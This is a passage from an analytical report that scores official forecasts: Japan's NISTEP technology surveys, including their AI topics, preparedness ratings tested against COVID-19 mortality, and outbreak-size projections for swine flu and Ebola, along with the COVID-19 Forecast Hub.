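The published figures still allow a rough estimate of how accurate the dates were. If half of the 1992 topics had dates that had passed by 2009, at most a fifth of those had fully come true, since only 10% of all the topics had. Counting only full realisation, most of those dates were too early. But panels also found that 20% to 30% of topics with dates still in the future had already come true, at least in part. Whether dates tended to be too early or too late depended on the field. In life science, 29 of the 46 topics that experts had dated after 2010 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and in space only one or two had, and energy and transport had low realisation rates generally.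 Yokoo suspects that experts assumed by habit that anything in biology takes a long time.

### A sheep and a cancer drug

The sixth survey missed a breakthrough in cloning by a laboratory that was ahead of all the others. The experts' median estimate for when livestock could be cloned from a body cell rather than an embryo was 2015. They answered shortly before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Dolly had been born in July 1996, so the estimate was about 19 years too late. Yokoo attributes the error to the method, because a median leaves out the few people who see a breakthrough coming. But there may have been no such people in the survey, since the Scottish team kept its work quiet until it published.

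The 1971 experts did better, even though they were forecasting much further ahead. They expected scientists to be able to produce genetically identical laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and a team in Hawaii reported cloned mice in 1998. But 2000 was the last year the survey covered, so the answer may have meant little more than "a long time from now".

Forecasts for drugs that stop cancer from spreading show the opposite error. The topic first appeared in 1977, and experts have predicted a later date in each survey since. The surveys from 1982 to 1992 have two dates because separate medicine and life science panels asked about it.

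| Survey | Predicted year | Wait until the earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 years |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 years |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 years |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 years |
| 2009 | 2023 for the drug, 2032 for general use | 14 years |

Over 32 years, the predicted date moved by 30 years. Each forecast looks reasonable alone, but a reader in 1992 who saw all the dates so far would have had good reason to doubt the newest one. The surveys would be more useful if NISTEP printed a topic's earlier dates beside the latest one, especially since experts in the second round see only the group's first-round answers.

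The year 2023 has passed, and no drug reliably prevents the spread of cancer in general, though some delay it in particular cancers. American regulators approved one for prostate cancer in 2018, after it delayed the spread by about two years in a trial. A panel using NISTEP's definitions could reasonably mark the topic as partly realised, and it would then count as a success in the realisation rate despite nearly half a century of wrong dates.

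### AI in the surveys

NISTEP keeps all the topics in a searchable database. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched it for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent and found 122 topics:

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

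The number of AI topics rises and falls with interest in AI, with a delay of a few years, because panels write the topics well before NISTEP publishes the results. The AI booms of the 1980s and 2010s produced the two peaks. None of the 832 topics in the survey published in 2010 mentioned AI. Two years later a neural network, a program that learns from examples, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the current wave of AI began.

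The keyword search missed some AI topics, such as one on automatic driving in the 2010 survey. In 2019 it found only one of the eleven topics under the heading "data science and AI", because the other ten, including the two that matter most today, did not have "AI" in their text. The true count for 2019 is at least 39. The dip around 2010 is probably real, but some of it may be a change of vocabulary, since researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" when it was out of favour.

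The 1987 experts gave the highest importance score of any AI topic in the nine surveys, 90 out of 100, to a robot for work in space. The lowest, 30, went to a home AI that would advise parents and children. People now routinely ask chatbots for such advice. The scores measured importance, not likelihood, but the experts clearly did not foresee where the demand would be. The 2009 panels made a similar mistake when they looked back at a 1977 forecast that programming by voice would be practical by 1996. They attributed its failure to a lack of need, but people now dictate instructions to AI programs that write the code.

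The 2019 survey is the best test, because NISTEP's *Delphi Survey Preliminary Results* (2019) gives two median years for every topic in computing. These are six of them:

| Topic (2019) | Works somewhere | In use in Japan | Position in December 2026 | Verdict on the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 2027 | 2029 | In mass use since about 2023 | 4 to 6 years too late |
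| Converses with people without awkwardness | 2028 | 2030 | In mass use since about 2023 | 5 to 7 years too late |
| Writes, debugs, verifies and tests programs automatically | 2029 | 2032 | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies | At least 3 years too late |
| Does a secretary's work, from arranging meetings to drafting reports and spending budgets | 2027 | 2030 | AI agents can do most of it, but few organisations let them spend money | Close for the technology |
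| Theory of why deep learning works | 2028 | 2030 | Partial theories, no agreed explanation | Too early to say |
| AI automates most tasks, and about 30% of working-age people do not work | 2032 | 2036 | Has not happened | Too early to say |

The first two rows are the clearest misses. CRDS's *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research 2025* (2025), from a Japanese government think tank, dates the breakthrough of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to 2022 and says it brought AI to the general public. The experts had expected to wait eight or nine years, but the wait was between three and four. They also had a strong hint. On 14 February 2019, six days before the first round opened, the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. As with Dolly, the news seems to have had little effect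 on the median.

The answer form may have made the forecasts worse. Experts in 2019 chose from five-year bands, the earliest of which was "2025 or before", so even a group that correctly expected fluent chatbots by 2022 could not have given that year. The medians were still too late, because they fell in the next band.

The experts also failed to distinguish near developments from distant ones. They gave natural conversation and the theory of deep learning the same pair of dates, 2028 and 2030. Natural conversation arrived in 2022, and the theory is still missing. They expected 84 of the 107 computing topics to become technically possible between 2026 and 2030. Answering "in about nine years" to every question would have given nearly the same list, so the thousands of replies added little to that simple rule.

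Some of the AI dates were close. The experts expected machine-learning tools that beginners could use by 2024, and in Japan by 2025, which was about right or slightly late. The forecasts for the six AI topics in the 2015 survey also look reasonable. Four of these topics were an AI that could follow and join a conversation, one that could teach foreign languages, one that could referee sport, and one that could make a first diagnosis for family doctors. All four exist at least in part. Of the 931 dated topics in that survey, 865 had a first-round median of 2025 or earlier, so the dates for these four were probably not far off. But the loose wording makes the forecasts easier to count as correct. For example, a system that calls the lines in tennis could count as a referee, or as a small part of one.

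For the 2025 survey, 4,761 experts considered 836 topics in two rounds between June and September 2024, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The AI topics are much bolder than in earlier surveys. They include an AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment, a general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists, and the measures society should take when AI surpasses humans. But Koiwai (2026) reports that none of the five topics experts rated most important was about AI. Recycling materials in battery production ranked first.

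A NISTEP panel would probably mark the hypothesis-testing AI as partly realised today, because in 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures in mathematics and took on a growing share of research at the companies that make them. "Outperforms specialists" is harder to judge, because the result depends on which specialists and which tasks. On NISTEP's usual schedule of about 20 years, panels would not assess the 2019 topics until around 2039 or the 2025 topics until the mid-2040s. That delay was tolerable for superconductors and traffic lights, but it is too long for a government that wants to learn from its AI forecasts.

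NISTEP's surveys give a median forecast year for each topic. The forecasts extend up to about 30 years ahead, though most fall within 20. Roughly 30% of the topics had not come true at all after about 20 years, and individual dates were wrong by between a year or two and several decades. The dates were too early for cancer drugs and much of energy and transport, and too late for cloning and for conversational and generative AI. NISTEP has checked its surveys more persistently than most official bodies have checked theirs, but it has counted how many topics came true without scoring the accuracy of the dates.

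## Pandemic preparedness ratings before COVID-19

Preparedness ratings describe only what a country has now, such as laboratories, trained staff and emergency plans, so they look even less like forecasts than Japan's surveys do. But governments pay attention to them because they expect these resources to save lives in an epidemic, and almost every rated country had an epidemic in 2020.

Three ratings of pandemic preparedness existed before COVID-19. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the International Health Regulations, which commit each country to being able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. WHO asks every government to assess itself against the regulations once a year. The response was poor at first, according to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*. Health ministries also have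 little reason to give themselves low scores.

In 2016 WHO added the Joint External Evaluation. Countries volunteer and assess themselves, then a team of foreign experts visits to review the result. The evaluation covers 19 areas, scored from 1 to 5. WHO meant the scores to help countries track their own progress, not to compare countries, but outsiders have compared them using an average of the 19 areas on a scale of 0 to 100. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean of 54 across 96 countries, with Canada highest at 93.

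Three organisations outside government produced the Global Health Security Index: the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It belongs in an audit of official bodies because it rated the same capacities for the same governments as the Joint External Evaluations, and Haider and colleagues found that the two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.82).

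Researchers for the index answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries using only public information, so a country could earn points for a published plan even if nobody could carry it out. They combined the answers into 34 indicators and then six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes how well a country is governed.

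The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, two months before the first reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and high-income countries averaged 51.9. The United States ranked first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. The index concluded that no country was fully prepared.

### Why a rating is an implied forecast

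Advice to build laboratories makes sense only if laboratories reduce deaths. So a rating implies that a country with a high score will, on average, lose fewer people in an epidemic than a similar country with a low score. Haider and colleagues tested this, and whether better-rated countries found their first case sooner.

Nobody had specified in advance whether to measure reported deaths or excess deaths, how long after the start of the pandemic to count them, or what "similar" meant. Researchers made these choices after the pandemic had begun, and the choices largely determined their findings.

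### The early tests

By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had found a case imported from China. Counting from 31 December, the typical "most prepared" country took 26 days to find its first, the typical "more prepared" country took 30, and the two "least prepared" countries took 27. Haider and colleagues found that the number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China predicted the date of detection much better than the ratings did.

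Haider and colleagues also compared the ratings with reported deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. Countries with higher ratings therefore tended to report more deaths, the opposite of what a good rating should show. After they adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, neither rating predicted deaths.

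Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, looked at 36 mostly rich countries on 15 May 2020. They ranked each one on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, and averaged the ranks. Countries that the index ranked higher did worse (a correlation of −0.41 between the two rankings). These are some of the figures:

| Country | Index score, 2019 | Reported deaths per million, 15 May 2020 |
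|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 75.6 | 326 |
| Australia | 75.5 | 4 |
| South Korea | 70.2 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 4 |
| Slovakia | 47.9 | 5 |

The combined ranking was a poor measure. It put the recovery rate at under 1% in Britain, the Netherlands and Norway, which can only be a gap in the records, and at 124% in New Zealand. But a ranking by deaths alone would also have put Britain and the Netherlands near the bottom.

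The date of measurement was a bigger problem, because the virus reached well-connected western countries first. Slovakia had seen little of it by May 2020, but by the end of 2021 it had reported about 3,000 deaths per million, more than the United States. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the larger European Union countries and Britain over time. Early in the pandemic the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the ratings implied.

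Better-rated countries still had higher death rates after adjusting for age alone, according to an article on the website Think Global Health that covered the fifty days after each country's first death. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries over a longer period and found no meaningful link between the ratings and rates of infection or death. It did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other. By late 2022 the index had failed most of the published tests, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

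### How under-counting can flip the sign

Most of the early tests of the ratings relied on reported deaths. To report deaths, a country needs diagnostic tests, doctors and a working registry, all of which the ratings reward. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries reported 74.6% of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported 8.8%.

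Take four invented countries. The table shows their scores, the deaths they reported per 100,000 people, and what two statisticians make of those reports.

| Country | Score | Reported deaths | Share reported, first estimate | True deaths, first estimate | Share reported, second estimate | True deaths, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 90% | 100 | 90% | 100 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 50% | 150 | 75% | 100 |
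| C | 40 | 50 | 25% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| D | 20 | 25 | 10% | 250 | 25% | 100 |

On reported deaths, the best-rated country did worst, and the correlation between ratings and deaths is 0.99. If the first statistician is right, the best-rated country did best and the correlation is −1. If the second is right, the ratings are unrelated to deaths. Both agree that poorly rated countries missed most of their deaths, but they disagree about how many, and nobody can settle that from the reports.

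### The later tests

Researchers then turned to excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used estimates for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. They also allowed for age, using this ratio:

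comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate

A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many excess deaths as its age structure would suggest. The correlation between the index and excess death rates was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-rated countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. After a further adjustment for income, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, about 12% of the world average of 1.79.

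The result depended on the source of the death estimates. With estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the link between the index and deaths disappeared. This is a real-data version of the dispute between the two statisticians in the table. Ledesma and colleagues point out that the WHO and *Economist* models rely more on reported deaths, which could make them less accurate. But many poor countries register few deaths, so IHME's figures for them are also largely model output. If that model is built to estimate more unreported deaths where health systems are weak, part of the link between the index and deaths comes from that assumption.

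Even the favourable correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. One of its components, a score for government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 and accounts for 36%, so including the other questions made the forecast worse than using that score alone. Several of the items closest to pandemic response were poor predictors, with correlations of −0.03 for emergency response operations and −0.12 for exercising response plans. Countries that had completed a Joint External Evaluation and the matching review of veterinary services tended to have slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.17).

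In *The Global Health Security Index*, published in December 2025, Boyd, Baker and Wilson analyzed islands separately from other places. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and controlled for income and corruption. Among non-islands, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 for a place that would otherwise have had 100. Among 47 islands, the score made no difference. Islands lost an average of 59 people per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. Islands can close their borders more easily, and the index gave little credit for doing so.

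The split is reasonable, but Boyd and colleagues made it after New Zealand's success was known. It also counts Britain as an island. Britain ranked second on the index and was one of the countries that fit it worst, so this removes a poor fit from the group where the index works. The death estimates came from the Global Burden of Disease project, which IHME coordinates, so the study is not independent support for the 2023 result.

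National income remains the hardest objection, because rich countries score well on the index and also have hospitals, savings and early access to vaccines. Joseph Dieleman of IHME and colleagues argued in 2024 that tests of the ratings had to account for income properly. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled deaths by including only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant in most years. These groups were small, which could hide a modest effect. Still, the study has the cleanest death data of any of the tests, and its findings suggest that the index mostly measured how rich and well run a country was.

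Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues wrote in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* (July 2026) that economic inequality had predicted how countries fared and preparedness measures had not. They cite Haider and colleagues' 2020 paper and a report from their own council, but do not discuss the later studies that found a link between preparedness and outcomes. In the 2023 data, the index's inequality indicator had a correlation of only −0.17 with deaths.

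### Capacity and performance

The developers of the Global Health Security Index replied to the early tests of it in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues). They described the index as an inventory of what a country can draw on, not a forecast of whether its leaders will use it. They compared their work to that of a fire inspector, who can check that the alarms work but not whether people will leave the building when the alarms ring.

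The high American score is defensible. The United States had excellent laboratories, but early rules slowed the spread of testing, states followed different policies and officials gave mixed messages. The American result was bad for the top-rated country, but less dismal than its reputation. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*, 62 countries had lower mortality ratios in the 2023 study, so about two-thirds of the 183 countries did worse than the United States.

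The reply does not work as a defence of the whole index. People sometimes ignore fire alarms, but if a thousand buildings with alarms lost as many people as a thousand similar buildings without them, there would be little reason to keep buying alarms. Bad luck or bad leadership can explain one country's failure, but not an average across 183 countries, because there is no reason why the best-equipped countries should also have had the worst leaders.

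A test written in October 2019 might have asked whether, among countries with reliable death records and similar ages, incomes and geography, those with higher scores would have fewer excess deaths over the whole pandemic. Finding no link, or finding that higher scores went with more deaths, would have counted against the ratings. Jang and colleagues come closest to running this test, and the index did not clearly pass.

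The index's makers also changed their position when the evidence improved. Christopher Isaac, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo signed both the 2021 reply, which says the index cannot predict what decision-makers will do, and the 2023 study, which says its results confirm "the expected relationship to preparedness". A negative correlation can support the index only if a positive one would count against it.

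Some evidence links preparedness ratings to outcomes for ordinary diseases. Boyd and colleagues had earlier found that ten more points on the index was associated with a 4.8% lower share of deaths from communicable diseases before the pandemic. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* reports a similar pattern for the Joint External Evaluation in 96 countries, but finds it had limited value for COVID-19. However, poverty raises deaths from tuberculosis and diarrhoea for many reasons, so any measure that tracks wealth could easily show the same pattern.

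### The Board's warning

In September 2019, a month before the index appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first annual report. WHO and the World Bank had set up the Board, a panel of senior political and health figures, the year before. The Board warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, and said the world was not prepared.

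People later treated the Board's warning as a prophecy. The Board correctly named a respiratory pathogen, which was more specific than a general warning about disease. Its death toll was an illustration modelled on the 1918 influenza. COVID-19 killed 15 to 18 million people in its first two years, roughly a fifth to a third of that toll, and the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020. The warning gave no date or probability and would have been just as true in 2009 or 2029, so by the rules set out earlier its timing "cannot be checked".

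If the Board had given a probability, its forecast could have been scored. The world had four influenza pandemics in the century before 2019, or about 4% a year. If the Board had put the chance of a pandemic in the following year at 20%, its Brier score would have been 0.64, against 0.92 for a forecast of 4% (lower is better), and it would have deserved credit. But if it had said 20% every year for 25 years, and one pandemic had come in that time, its average score would have been 0.064, worse than the 0.038 from forecasting 4% every year.

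The statement that the world was unprepared deserves a little more credit, since governments did run short of masks, tests and hospital beds. But it was a safe claim, because a strict enough examiner could make it in any year, and the index's average of 40.2 implied the same thing. The Board's most useful contribution was probably its list of steps for governments and the United Nations to take by September 2020, because someone could check whether they had met the deadline, though the pandemic arrived before then.

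### What the makers changed

The 2021 edition of the index has 37 indicators instead of 34. Its questions cover plans for measures such as distancing, and whether people trust medical advice. The United States still came first, with 75.9, but because the questions changed, its drop from 83.5 does not measure a decline in preparedness. Rose and colleagues recommended adding social and political factors, after finding that corruption, social cohesion and being an island were more strongly linked to deaths than most of the index's own indicators. Boyd and colleagues want the index to give more weight to border controls.

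WHO also revised its own tools, expanding the annual self-report in 2021 and issuing a third edition of the Joint External Evaluation in 2022, with 56 indicators instead of 49. The added indicators make the inventory more complete, but they will improve forecasts only if someone gives more weight to the items that mattered, and the 2023 figures suggest that many did not matter much. A revision fitted to COVID-19 could also give poor forecasts for a disease that mainly kills children or spreads through water. None of these changes specifies in advance which deaths to count after the next pandemic.

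The ratings described the present but implied a forecast, and the Board's warning was a general prediction. Neither specified a time frame, but the pandemic came within four years of the first external evaluations and within months of the index and the warning. The error cannot naturally be expressed as a percentage. The correlation between the index and deaths ranged from about 0.5 in the wrong direction to about 0.5 in the right one, depending on which countries, date and death estimates were used. The index rated rich, well-connected countries such as the United States and Britain too high, and isolated ones such as New Zealand and Iceland too low. Its makers tested it against the pandemic and published the results, including unfavourable ones, while outside researchers carried out most of the tests of WHO's evaluations.

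## Official forecasts of outbreak size

Preparedness ratings only imply a forecast, but once an outbreak starts, governments ask their scientists how many people will fall ill or die. Two American estimates, of up to 90,000 deaths from swine flu in 2009 and up to 1.4 million cases of Ebola in 2014, became famous for being too high. Both came with caveats, so they cannot simply be counted as wrong. A fairer sample comes from COVID-19, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had produced the Ebola estimate, helped to collect forecasts from dozens of teams every week, and researchers scored them all.

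### Swine flu, 2009

A new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico in April 2009 and soon reached the United States. In June, President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers, to review the country's preparations for a second wave in the autumn. The left-hand figures in this table are the "plausible scenario" in PCAST's *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009). The right-hand figures come from *Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (2011), which extrapolated from laboratory-confirmed hospital cases and corrected for under-reporting.

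| | Scenario, August 2009 | Later estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms | 60–120 million | 60.8 million (43.3–89.3 million) |
| Hospital admissions | up to 1.8 million | 274,000 (195,000–403,000) |
| Deaths | 30,000–90,000 | 12,469 (8,868–18,306) |
| Deaths per 100,000 people ill | 50–75 | about 21 |

About as many people fell ill as in the mildest version of the scenario, but fewer than half as many died. The scenario's main error was therefore to overestimate how deadly the virus was. The comparison slightly favors PCAST, because the later estimate also counts the spring wave, while the scenario covered only the autumn and winter.

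The response does not explain the gap. *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus* (2013) estimates that vaccination prevented 200 to 500 deaths. Antiviral drugs and other measures probably saved more people, but they would have had to save about 17,000 to close the gap with even the lowest figure. PCAST's summary also attached no condition such as "if the government does nothing more", so an unmet condition can't explain the low death toll.

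PCAST correctly expected deaths to be concentrated among children and young adults. Ordinary flu mainly kills people over 65, but 87% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65. PCAST also correctly warned that infections might peak in mid-October, just as the first large supplies of vaccine arrived, which would make vaccination much less useful. Vaccination began in October, infections peaked late that month, and the programme saved few lives. PCAST had recommended having vaccine ready by mid-September for up to 40 million people.

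The press concentrated on the deaths. PCAST had written that "this is a planning scenario, not a prediction", but on the day of publication the White House's *Diligence on H1N1* (2009) said that the report "laid out predictions as best it could". ABC News's *Up to Half of U.S. Population Could Get Swine Flu* (Kerley, Owens and Bass, 2009) kept the words "plausible scenario", but other outlets dropped them, as in EHS Today's *President's Advisors Predict as many as 90,000 H1N1 Flu Deaths*. The low end of the range, 30,000 deaths, received less attention, although it is about the toll of an average flu season, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Swine Flu*. Federal health officials had already described the virus as roughly as severe as seasonal flu, according to CIDRAP's *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009), and even that was too pessimistic about deaths.

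In July 2009 the British government's reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths, which per head of population was about 3.6 times PCAST's upper figure. PCAST itself described its scenario as a third as severe as a "reasonable worst case" planning assumption, in a passage quoted by the Deccan Herald. British officials cut their figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as they learned how mild most cases were, and the final count was about 460 deaths. British officials and PCAST gave no probabilities for their scenarios, so a hospital manager could not tell whether PCAST's 90,000 deaths was a serious possibility or a remote one.

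### Ebola, 2014

Critics accused WHO of overreacting to swine flu and then of reacting too slowly to Ebola (Bausch and Edmunds, 2018, *Real-Time Modeling Should Be Routinely Integrated into Outbreak Response*). By late August 2014 the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was growing exponentially, and CDC built a spreadsheet model to forecast its course.

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, divided patients into three groups. Some were in hospitals or special treatment units, some were at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and the rest were at home without effective isolation. Each patient was infectious for six days. The number of people a patient infected per day was 0.02 in a treatment unit, 0.03 with precautions at home and 0.3 without them. If a, b and c are the shares of patients in these groups,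 the average number of people each patient infects is:

R = 6 × (0.02a + 0.03b + 0.3c)

In the model, 10% of Liberia's patients in August were in treatment units and 8% were taking precautions elsewhere, which gives a reproduction number (R) of 1.5, so the epidemic grows. If those shares rise to 25% and 45%, R falls to 0.65 and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had been growing. CDC based its target of getting 70% of patients into safer settings on this calculation. On the same figures, growth would stop once a little under half of patients were in such settings.

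With the shares unchanged, the model projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. CDC suspected that official counts missed many cases, so it also multiplied this figure by 2.5 to get 1.4 million. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), researchers derived the 2.5 by comparing the model's number of hospital beds in use on a single day in August with experts' opinion of the real number.

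Nearly all of the projected cases were in Liberia, where cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days, against 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. KFF's *Measuring the Impact of Ebola* (2014) equated 1.4 million cases with 14% of the two countries' combined population, but that number would have been about 30% of Liberia's population. The result was very sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from the model's figure of about 6,000 Liberian cases at the end of September, doubling every 20 days gives about 127,000 cases by 27 December, and doubling every 15 days gives about 350,000.

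Meltzer and colleagues stated that their figures assumed no additional interventions and no changes in how communities behaved. They wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the promised aid arrived, and that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months. The best-known figure was a projection nearly five months beyond the data. CDC called the estimates "a warning and a call to action" and did not guarantee their accuracy.

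Most reporters kept the condition but called the figure a worst-case scenario, as Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, and KFF did. The figure was a continuation of the trend at the time, and the outbreak could have become worse than that. International Business Times wrote in the headline of *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) that CDC had "predicted" 1.4 million cases, although it also reported that CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, was optimistic that this would not happen.

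The whole epidemic, including Guinea, produced just over 28,000 reported cases. The table compares the model's uncorrected projections with the reported cases.

| Country | Date | Projected | Reported | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 9 September 2014 | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.09 |
| Liberia | 31 October 2014 | about 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| Liberia | 27 December 2014 | about 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
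| Sierra Leone | 13 September 2014 | 1,505 | 1,620 | 0.93 |
| Sierra Leone | 27 December 2014 | about 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.81 |

The December figures are from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), which checked the agency's own forecasts unusually soon after they were made. The model forecast cases well two weeks ahead but very badly four months ahead in Liberia.

### Did the forecast prevent its own outcome?

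A self-defeating forecast fails because people believe it and act on it. In its account of its own role, *Ebola in West Africa*, CDC credits the model with increasing the speed and scale of the international response. That is plausible, but any forecaster can say the same after a miss, so the claim needs evidence that the response was large and early enough to explain the gap between forecast and outcome.

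According to CDC's own later figures, weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, about a week before the agency published the forecast. The publicity may have helped to end the epidemic sooner, but it can hardly have stopped the exponential growth behind the 1.4 million figure. Aid workers, the Liberian government and frightened communities were already changing the course of the epidemic, so the forecast's condition probably no longer held by the time most people read it.

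Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated the effect of the response in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. They adjusted the model until it matched the reported cases, which required placing 20% of patients in treatment units and 35% in safer community settings. When they reran the model with all of these patients at home without isolation, it produced 9,097 more cases.

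Adding these to the 6,218 cases in the matched model gives about 15,300 cases without any isolation, well short of the 23,000 in the original forecast. Isolating patients accounts for a little over half of the forecast's error by the end of October. The true share may be lower, because the original forecast assumed that 18% of patients would still be isolated. The rest of the error must come from changes in behaviour before 23 September or from an initial growth rate that was too high.

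The method also tends to overstate the effect of the response. Washington and Meltzer used the fall in cases to infer what shares of patients were isolated, rather than counting them. If people stopped visiting sick relatives, the resulting drop in cases would appear in the model as better isolation. Because Meltzer worked on both studies and used the same model, the second is not an independent test of the first.

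Sierra Leone's figures are harder to explain, because the country also received help yet reported more cases than the model had projected without extra help. Better reporting might account for the excess, since CDC lowered its correction for missed cases there from 2.5 to 2.0, which alone would raise the reported number by a quarter. But then the epidemic would have grown about as fast with the response as the model had projected without it.

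Other modellers made similar errors. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published studies. Of 22 forecasts that assumed no further response, 18 were too high. The average percentage error rose by 29% for each extra week forecast ahead, or about 13-fold over ten weeks. Models that allowed growth to slow had errors about 90% lower. They could do this with a simple mathematical term, without any theory of why growth slowed. Such models were available during the epidemic, including one in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* in which hospital admissions and safe burials change over time.

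CDC's January update allowed for some change, gave lower and upper bounds for 20 March 2015, and was much more accurate. It was still too high for Guinea, where the lower bound was 4,600 cases and the whole epidemic ended with about 3,800.

A small outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2017 gives clearer evidence that a response prevented cases. Eight people had caught Ebola before a response team arrived on 15 May. *Using real-time modelling to inform the 2017 Ebola outbreak response* estimates a 97% chance of further cases without the team, but there were none. However, the estimate is based on only eight patients, and the plausible values of R, the average number of people each patient infects, ranged from 0.67 to 2.81. The outbreak may already have been dying out, as it would if R were below 1.

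An agency could make this question much easier to answer by deciding in advance what would count as a response. CDC's projection would have been easier to judge if it had come with a plan to count isolated patients every week and rerun the model with those counts. The agency published the model as a spreadsheet, so outsiders could have rerun it too, but nobody had reliable counts to enter.

### Scoring every forecast: the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

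In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes its rules. Any team could submit forecasts in the standard format, whether or not it belonged to a university or company. The Hub stored each submission publicly with a time stamp, so nobody could revise a forecast later unnoticed. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions.

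The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, so teams had to allow for whatever governments, the public and the virus might do. A team that expected a lockdown had to include its effect, and could not excuse a wrong forecast by saying that people had changed their behaviour. Most models still made assumptions about behaviour, but they scored worse if those assumptions were wrong.

Teams gave a spread of values for the coming weeks, not just a single number. For deaths they supplied 23 points, from a level they thought had only a 1% chance of being too high to one with a 99% chance. The points form eleven ranges around a middle estimate, and the Hub compared them with counts kept by Johns Hopkins University. Each range receives an interval score. For a range from l to u that should miss the truth a fraction α of the time, the score is:

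interval score = (u − l) + (2 / α) × (distance by which the truth fell outside the range)

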